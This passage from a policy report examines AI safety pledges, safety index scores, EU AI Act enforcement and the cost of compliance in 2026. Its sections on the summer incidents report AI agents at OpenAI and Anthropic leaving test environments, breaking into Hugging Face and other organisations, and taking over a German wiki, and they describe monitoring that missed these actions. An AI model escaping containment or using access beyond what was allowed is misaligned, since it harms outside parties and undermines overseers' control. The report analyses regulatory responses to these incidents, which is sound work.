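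A company can score low on this index without having broken a promise. The White House commitments covered public reporting on capabilities, limitations and safety tests, but not disclosure of training data or computation, two of the subjects companies are most secretive about. This helps explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rank near the top in Wang's study but in the middle here. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

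### The AI Safety Index, December 2025 and July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of companies' safety practices. The institute collects public documents and company survey answers, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The overall score is an average on the American school scale, where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

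| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – |

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three companies' scores hardly changed. Between the editions, the panel lost two members and gained one, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. Differences of a few hundredths of a point therefore mean nothing, but the drops at xAI and DeepSeek are more likely to be real. xAI had answered the survey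 before but didn't in 2026, so the panel had less information about it.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though the panel criticised the company for retreating from its pause pledge. A single grade doesn't show when a framework has become more detailed but its most important promise has weakened.

The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its views affect what it measures. In December it advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. A company that disagrees could lose marks without breaking any promise. The institute leaves the grading to independent experts and publishes the evidence they use, so readers can more easily discount the parts they disagree with.

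Mistral, the only EU company in the index, came last. It had no published safety framework, did badly on safety benchmarks and did not answer the survey. The institute calls the contrast with Europe's leadership in regulation "European dissonance". But the AI Act also covers the American companies in the index, so comparing Mistral with them is a poor test of the law. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could fine anyone. Mistral may also have given the AI Office documents that the public cannot see, though a confidential framework would not satisfy its Seoul promise to publish one.

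### Did the pledges change what companies do?

Companies may have changed their behaviour because of a pledge, or pledged what they were already doing. The White House scores fit the second explanation fairly well. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have advertised anyway.

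The Seoul commitments provide better evidence of change because there is a record from before the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that three of the original sixteen signatories already had detailed policies, so for them the pledge partly described existing practice. Of the other thirteen, seven had published a framework by March 2025, most of them close to the deadline, which is hard to explain if the pledge made no difference.

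The AI Act may also have contributed, since companies knew after it became law in August 2024 that safety duties were coming. China offers a rough comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments and have not published frameworks, but the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published any by November 2025 either. Signing seems to have mattered less in China, perhaps because Chinese developers pay more attention to their own government's rules.

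Publishing a framework changes little unless the company also changes what it does. Anthropic gives the most direct account of a policy affecting its products. According to Anthropic, its 2023 framework pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. The company also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic is describing its own success, but alongside these claims it admits that other parts of the plan had failed.

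Anthropic said that it could implement those safeguards alone, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. This fits the wider pattern, in which developers have kept promises that require modest resources and produce a visible result more often than promises that could make them fall behind competitors. Under the White House Accord, too, outsiders will be able to see whether each company hires an auditor on time, but not necessarily what the auditor finds.

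The effect of pledges is becoming harder to separate from the effect of law. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so a new one no longer shows that a company is keeping a voluntary promise.

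## What has the AI Act changed so far?

The AI Act's clearest effect so far is that a public authority now receives regular, mostly confidential information about frontier models and can legally demand more. There is much less evidence that the Act has changed how companies build and test those models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Its first difficult case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. By 6 December the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests.

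### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most leading Western developers signed the Code of Practice about a year before the Commission could fine them. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

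Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules overreach.

Signing the Code required fairly little change from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had published safety frameworks before it existed. A signature is also weak evidence of what a company does. Mistral signed but still had no published safety framework in July 2026, though the Code does not normally require companies to publish one.

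The Commission has also published a list of more than 180 signatories to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content. The list appeared in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What companies have disclosed because of the Act

Most of the new information goes to the AI Office. In the year before it could fine anyone, the office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical discussions with them about how to assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

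The Act probably caused this flow of information, since it requires providers to notify the Commission about their most advanced models. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because the Commission is describing its own work and outsiders cannot see whether a dialogue led any company to add a test, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release.

The main public disclosure the Act requires is a summary of training data. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major companies appeared slow to comply and that disclosures remained vague. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, so some of the missing summaries are not late, but those for newer models are.

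Several developers published fuller safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026. California's law was probably a bigger reason for this than the EU's Code, because the Code mainly requires companies to send a copy of their framework to the AI Office.

The Act may also have helped official testers get access to models. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office had any power to demand it. The prospect of compulsory access may have encouraged the offer, though a company might also want a cybersecurity agency to see a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

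### The AI Office's staff and advisers

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The model evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June, Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety out of 140. The figures come from different dates and may not cover the same posts, but by each count, about 40 people appear to do most of the technical work on frontier models.

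The AI Office's staff have to read the frameworks and model reports that signatories send, and follow up the office's own requests to dozens of companies. The Digital Omnibus added to this workload by making the office responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

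Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The scientific panel's 60 members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advise the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission wants to use specialised AI safety firms too, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

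The office opened three channels for reports from outside:

- a complaint tool for anyone who thinks a provider of an AI system under the office's supervision has broken the Act
- a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or models
- a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of a breach

The whistleblower tool may matter most for frontier AI, because customers and the public cannot observe what happens to a model before its release.

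With so few staff, the office has to choose which risks to pursue. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the office should not focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control, and that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". Discrimination and invasions of privacy may affect more people today, but national authorities can pursue many of those harms. Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on frontier models.

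The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

### Which request for information was which

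On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, the AI Office formally asked model providers for information for the first time, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents model providers. News reports date the first requests to 24 August, 29 August or October, partly because the office sent more than one set. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The document was called a "Simple request for information", but providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

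Two days later MLex, a regulatory news service, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote about the same requests on LinkedIn the following weekend, which is where the date of 29 August comes from. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed the same August requests again on 1 September.

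In response to the August questions, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules, including the training data summary, while a smaller group of frontier developers had to provide information about security and safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission left some developers out because it was already in close dialogue with them. The October requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the summer's incidents.

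| Date | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright policies and training data summaries |
| Late August 2026 | Selected frontier developers | Protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring after release |
| By 9 October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The incidents, and whether they affected organisations in the EU |

Two speeches by Virkkunen in October make the sequence harder to follow. On 9 October, she told the scientific panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 14 October, she again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as subjects of the requests, without naming any company. This list matches the August questions to frontier developers, but some news reports connected it with the October requests to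 OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commission has not published the list of who received the security questions. The news site Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had, and none had answered when it published its report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta, which refused to sign the Code, gets closer scrutiny than the companies that signed. The Commission had said that non-signatories should expect this.

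### Who learned of the summer incidents, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The damage at Hugging Face was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records that no customer data was stolen.

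| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | It noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | On-call staff at OpenAI | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and they let the test continue |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| Before 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI told it privately |
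| 21 July | The public | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| Before 30 July | European Commission | Anthropic told it privately |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic announced its own incidents |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the dates of the two July announcements about Hugging Face. Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials gave no dates and did not describe these briefings as reports required by the Act.

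The Act may have helped the Commission learn of the incidents early. Both companies had been in contact with the AI Office for about a year, and when OpenAI made its announcement, the Office was less than two weeks from gaining the power to fine them. But the companies might have briefed a major regulator without such a law. Either way, the public learned of the incidents from companies' own announcements.

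OpenAI's public account also changed over time. Two of its employees described the incident at a security conference on 5 August. Küsters wrote in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary on their talk, that monitoring had missed the agents' behaviour, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August revealed the earlier warnings in May and June. The company had missed or failed to act on several of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but its first account gave readers a much more favourable picture of what its staff could have known, and a company that publishes voluntarily decides when to correct that picture.

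OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission in a separate case. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged the report but would not say when it arrived.

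Reports of serious incidents are due "without undue delay", and Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. It isn't clear that the case met the definition, since nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The case also exposed a practical weakness in the duty to report, which depends on companies noticing incidents. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office found this one.

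### From voluntary documents to formal requests

On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in contact with both companies and might follow up more formally. On 11 September, Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

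OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already reported the Commission's demand for information on 9 October. The scientific panel held a special meeting that day about models escaping their developers' control.

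This sequence is the best evidence so far that a binding law changes what a regulator can learn. When the voluntary documents were inadequate, the AI Office could demand better ones and fine a company that withheld or falsified its answers. Japan's government had no such powers when companies did not cooperate with its inquiries.

The AI Office could have sent formal requests about the incidents on 2 August, but it apparently waited about two months. Asking for voluntary cooperation first may have produced some answers sooner, but it also let the companies choose what to hand over.

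On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission had not done so by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

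The Commission moved at a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against several other platforms. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic before late 2027 would therefore be fast by recent standards.

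MLex also mentions incidents involving Meta's models, and Virkkunen told the panel about others at Google DeepMind and at independent organisations that evaluate models. The proceedings reported in December concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does the research exclusion cover these tests?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the duty to report in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

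A Commission official read the Act differently. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, citing Euronews, reports that the official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

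The official's reading suits the law's purpose, since an unreleased model can harm outsiders as much as a released one, but the text supports it less clearly. Article 2(8) ends the exclusion when a company releases a model or puts it into service, and does not mention escape. Under this reading, a company would also learn only after an accident that the Act had applied to its test. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials that companies deliberately run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models away from the internet.

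The Commission has other arguments, and some of them depend on facts that are not yet public:

- **One of the models had a name and a product behind it.** Arnold and Llerena report that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exclusion would not cover OpenAI's testing of it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June, and the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.
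- **A model's lifecycle starts before its release.** The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have a section on this. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide by an accountancy firm, explains that the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development, and that providers must manage systemic risks throughout. This would help the Commission most if the unreleased model came from the same training run as a model already on sale.
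- **The company may have assessed its risks badly.** People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on how OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for the tests. It would still need to explain why the duty to assess risks covered them.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that there is a case for applying the Act once a company deploys an AI system internally. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. But Apollo Research accepts that the exclusion covers testing before any deployment, internal or external. That probably includes a safety evaluation of a new model, unless OpenAI was already using the model for other work.

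Based on the public facts, OpenAI seems to have the better textual argument about the unreleased model, and the Commission has a good one about Sol if Sol was on the EU market. Less is public about the models in Anthropic's tests, so the two cases could end differently. The Commission could clarify its position through guidance, but only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 2 means.

The answer also matters for developers other than these two companies. Developers run many of their most dangerous tests before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off, to find out what a model can do. If the exclusion covers all these tests, the AI Office may have no right to a report when one goes wrong. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on scheduled ones.

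A broad duty would also have a drawback. A company that tests its models thoroughly will discover more problems, so punishing companies for every problem they report would give them a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Their proposals are for American law, but the AI Office could reduce the same risk by treating a prompt report more leniently than a late or missing one.

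### What other governments did about the same incidents

| Authority | Did the law require a report? | Main steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Disputed | Formal requests to both companies; proceedings in preparation |
| US Congress | No federal duty | Two bills |
| California | Arguably not | Any report would be confidential |
| Other US states | No duty in force | A subpoena from Alabama; 15 states told OpenAI to keep its documents |
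| United Kingdom | No | Proposed powers to investigate AI-related cyber incidents |
| Japan | No | Proposed duty to report serious harm |

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the other bill, the FRONTIER Act. Both bills had sponsors from both parties, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

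These bills were proposals for future incidents and gave officials no power to investigate this one.

California already had a reporting law, SB 53, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it covered the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the breach could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The breach arguably met this requirement, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not intend an attack on a real company. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means. The hardest requirement to meet would be showing that such a limited incident materially increased catastrophic risk.

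New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have helped even if they had been in force. The EU's Code is broader because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is injured. A company could still argue that the research exclusion applies.

Public records also don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported anything to California. Companies submit reports through a confidential channel (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first summary of reported incidents is due in 2027.

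Attorneys general elsewhere relied on more general powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can produce detailed evidence without an AI statute, but it usually comes after the harm has become public.

Agents had also taken unauthorised action during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the institute could compare the companies' accounts with its own experience. But it could not make OpenAI or Anthropic explain what had happened. The government's October amendment to its cybersecurity bill is meant to help officials investigate such incidents.

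Japan's November outline would cover AI that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. That description fits the summer's incidents fairly well. But Japanese officials were already worried in June about cyberattacks using advanced models, so the incidents are probably not the only reason for the change.

Other governments may also benefit from what the AI Office learns. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have confidentiality agreements with them. Under such agreements, officials in Washington, London or Tokyo could see information they cannot demand under their own laws.

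## Do binding rules slow innovation?

The AI Act has probably done little so far to slow the development of frontier models. Compliance costs less than 1.5 percent of the investment needed to build a general-purpose model, according to the most specific estimate. Companies that kept AI products out of the EU have mostly blamed data protection or competition law. The evidence that EU rules can reduce investment in young companies is better, but it comes from the data protection law, which covers far more businesses than the Act's rules for models. Europe also had much less venture capital than the United States before either law applied.

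### The cost of complying

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, estimates what a developer would spend on extra evaluations, documentation and quality management for one model. It assumes that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need five more staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries. An outside evaluation would add about €101,000. Larger models would need longer evaluations, but documentation and quality management would cost €360,000 whatever the model's size.

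| Training computation | Compliance cost | Total investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) | €1.0 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Actual costs could exceed these figures, because the Code of Practice includes work that the estimate leaves out, such as monitoring after release, regular updates to the model report and protection against theft. The Future Society treated the figures as an upper bound because they relate to a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other texts under negotiation. But it was also campaigning for stricter rules, which gave it a reason to show that they would be cheap.

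The percentages are low partly because they are based on the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million. Compliance would cost between 2 and 3 percent of that, about ten times the share in the table. However, training has become much more expensive since GPT-4. The same paper quotes Anthropic's Amodei predicting that frontier training runs in 2024 would cost around $1 billion. Even if The Future Society's estimate were ten times too low, compliance would cost only about 1 percent of such a run.

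Safeguards and delays could cost developers far more than preparing documents. OpenAI's new monitoring for its Astra model increased computation by about 20 percent, and a law requiring every developer to do similar monitoring would be expensive. If a new model would earn €50 million a week, finishing its tests two weeks later would delay €100 million in sales, about a hundred times the estimated cost of compliance. The Act does not normally require developers to wait for official approval, so any delay depends on how long a company's own tests take and whether it would have run them anyway.

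### Why much higher figures circulate

People often quote cost estimates for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, as if they applied to general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article about the Code of Practice, cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. That estimate is for a high-risk system, which the Code does not cover.

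*Red Teaming AI Policy* gives a cost of up to €400,000, or an extra 17 percent on development, for "AI systems and models" together. It also cites fines of up to 7 percent of revenue, but those apply to banned practices, and the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent. For the 10^25 FLOP model in the table, an extra 17 percent would be about €40 million, forty times The Future Society's estimate.

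The estimated costs for high-risk systems still matter for the wider economy. A frontier developer would hardly notice a bill of €400,000, but it might force a start-up selling recruitment software to hire several fewer engineers.

### Which products reached Europe late

The table lists prominent delays since 2024 and the reasons the companies gave.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Length of delay | Law at issue |
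|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived at the end of March 2025, after an American launch in October 2024 | Five months | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Nine months | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | The licence excluded EU companies from September 2024, and still did for Llama 4 in April 2025 | At least seven months | Mainly data protection |
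| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Apple announced in June 2026 that it would not launch with iOS 27 | No end date given | Digital Markets Act |

The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some of their services to rivals. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that regulators had rejected all its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting other assistants. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that the EU held Apple responsible for the delay. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) notes that Apple gave no timeline.

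The AI Act probably did not cause Apple's delay, because it would also apply to Siri AI on Mac computers, where Apple planned to offer the assistant to Europeans. The competition rules at issue concern iPhones and iPads.

Meta's choices also suggest that the rules for frontier models were not what kept its models out of Europe. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 there, including a version trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the AI Act's threshold. That same month it said it would withhold its upcoming image-processing models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, but the underlying dispute was over training on Europeans' personal data.

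Some delays have little to do with EU law. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, reached the EU almost twelve weeks after its American launch in December 2024, but it reached the United Kingdom just as late. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple may have needed part of the five-month delay to add those languages. Companies that want a law changed also have an incentive to blame it for delays.

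The 2024 delays came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, although companies could have been preparing for them. A company may drop a European launch without announcing it, so public cases give an incomplete picture. But the best-known withdrawal of frontier models from European users, in June 2026, followed a US government order.

### What data protection law did to investment

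The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018, so economists have had time to study how investment changed afterwards. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much the gap between two places changed after the law.

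After the GDPR, the number of monthly investment deals in EU companies fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the study's publisher. The fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied more on data, 34 percent for early-stage deals and 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

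A relative fall does not have to mean fewer deals. If the EU had 100 deals a month before and after the law, while the United States went from 100 to 135, the method would show a fall of about 26 percent. An American boom is an unlikely explanation here, because the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results and the fall for data-related companies came only after the GDPR took effect. It is harder to know how long the effect lasted, because the data stop after less than a year.

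American investors seem to account for part of the change. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that they made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR and invested less money, especially in newer and data-related companies. According to a summary by ITIF (2025), a US think tank, the study covered nearly 100,000 deals, and those led by American investors in the EU fell 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Investors partly made up for this by joining groups led by Europeans.

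The revised *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) stresses that American investors less often led a funding round or invested alone. This can hurt a start-up even if it finds the money elsewhere, because lead investors assess the company and organise its financing. But the 2021 and 2025 studies share authors and cover nearly the same years, so they do not independently confirm each other.

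The GDPR is a poor analogy for the AI Act's rules on frontier models. The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, including a two-person start-up, and national authorities can interpret it differently. The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to a handful of developers, all supervised by one regulator. The analogy works better for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which also apply to small companies and rely on national authorities for enforcement.

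### Evidence from other rules, and from the AI Act itself

Another EU law, the regulation of crypto-assets, seems to have attracted investment. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency start-ups with companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. They found that the regulation raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17 percent, but early-stage funding did not change significantly. One explanation is that clear legal status is most valuable to established companies that want to expand. Cryptocurrency businesses had an unusually uncertain legal position beforehand, so AI companies might gain less.

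*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses 4.7 million patent applications to test the effects of the GDPR, the EU's climate programme and the AI Act. EU innovation did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and the EU did better than the United States in AI patents. After the GDPR, European patents in data privacy fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation.

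These results are weak evidence about frontier AI. Leading developers protect much of their work as trade secrets, and patents are a poor measure of how capable their models are. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, while the patent database dates from February 2026. The EU also introduced the Act alongside large subsidies for chips and digital research. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that regulation combined with such support encouraged innovation, but the support might have done so without the regulation.

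Start-ups may have reacted before the Act became law. The number of new AI companies in the EU fell relative to the United States after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared during the same period and set off a boom centred on American companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the proposal caused. In healthcare, device approvals and patent filings for AI products showed no lasting change after the proposal.

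### Do the rules favour large companies?

The Future Society's estimates show why fixed costs worry small developers. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times as much computation as one trained with 10^24, but its estimated compliance cost is only about 70 percent higher. As a share of investment, the compliance cost is almost twenty times as high for the smaller model.

The final Act avoids much of this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk, and the Code lets smaller companies meet some commitments more simply. The problem remains for smaller companies that reach the frontier. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged that draft's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. That is less reassuring for a company like Mistral, which competes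 with American developers that have much more money and larger legal teams.

Fines can also burden smaller model providers more, because the maximum is never below €15 million. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lowered the maximum for many breaches by "small mid-caps", companies just too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. It did not change the separate article on fines for providers of general-purpose models.

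Rules that treat everyone fairly may still benefit big companies if compliance is cheap for them. In the GDPR study, the effect on investment was particularly strong for the youngest companies. If the AI Act has a similar effect, it will probably be among start-ups that sell high-risk applications, since very few young companies train models above the threshold.

### Other reasons Europe lags

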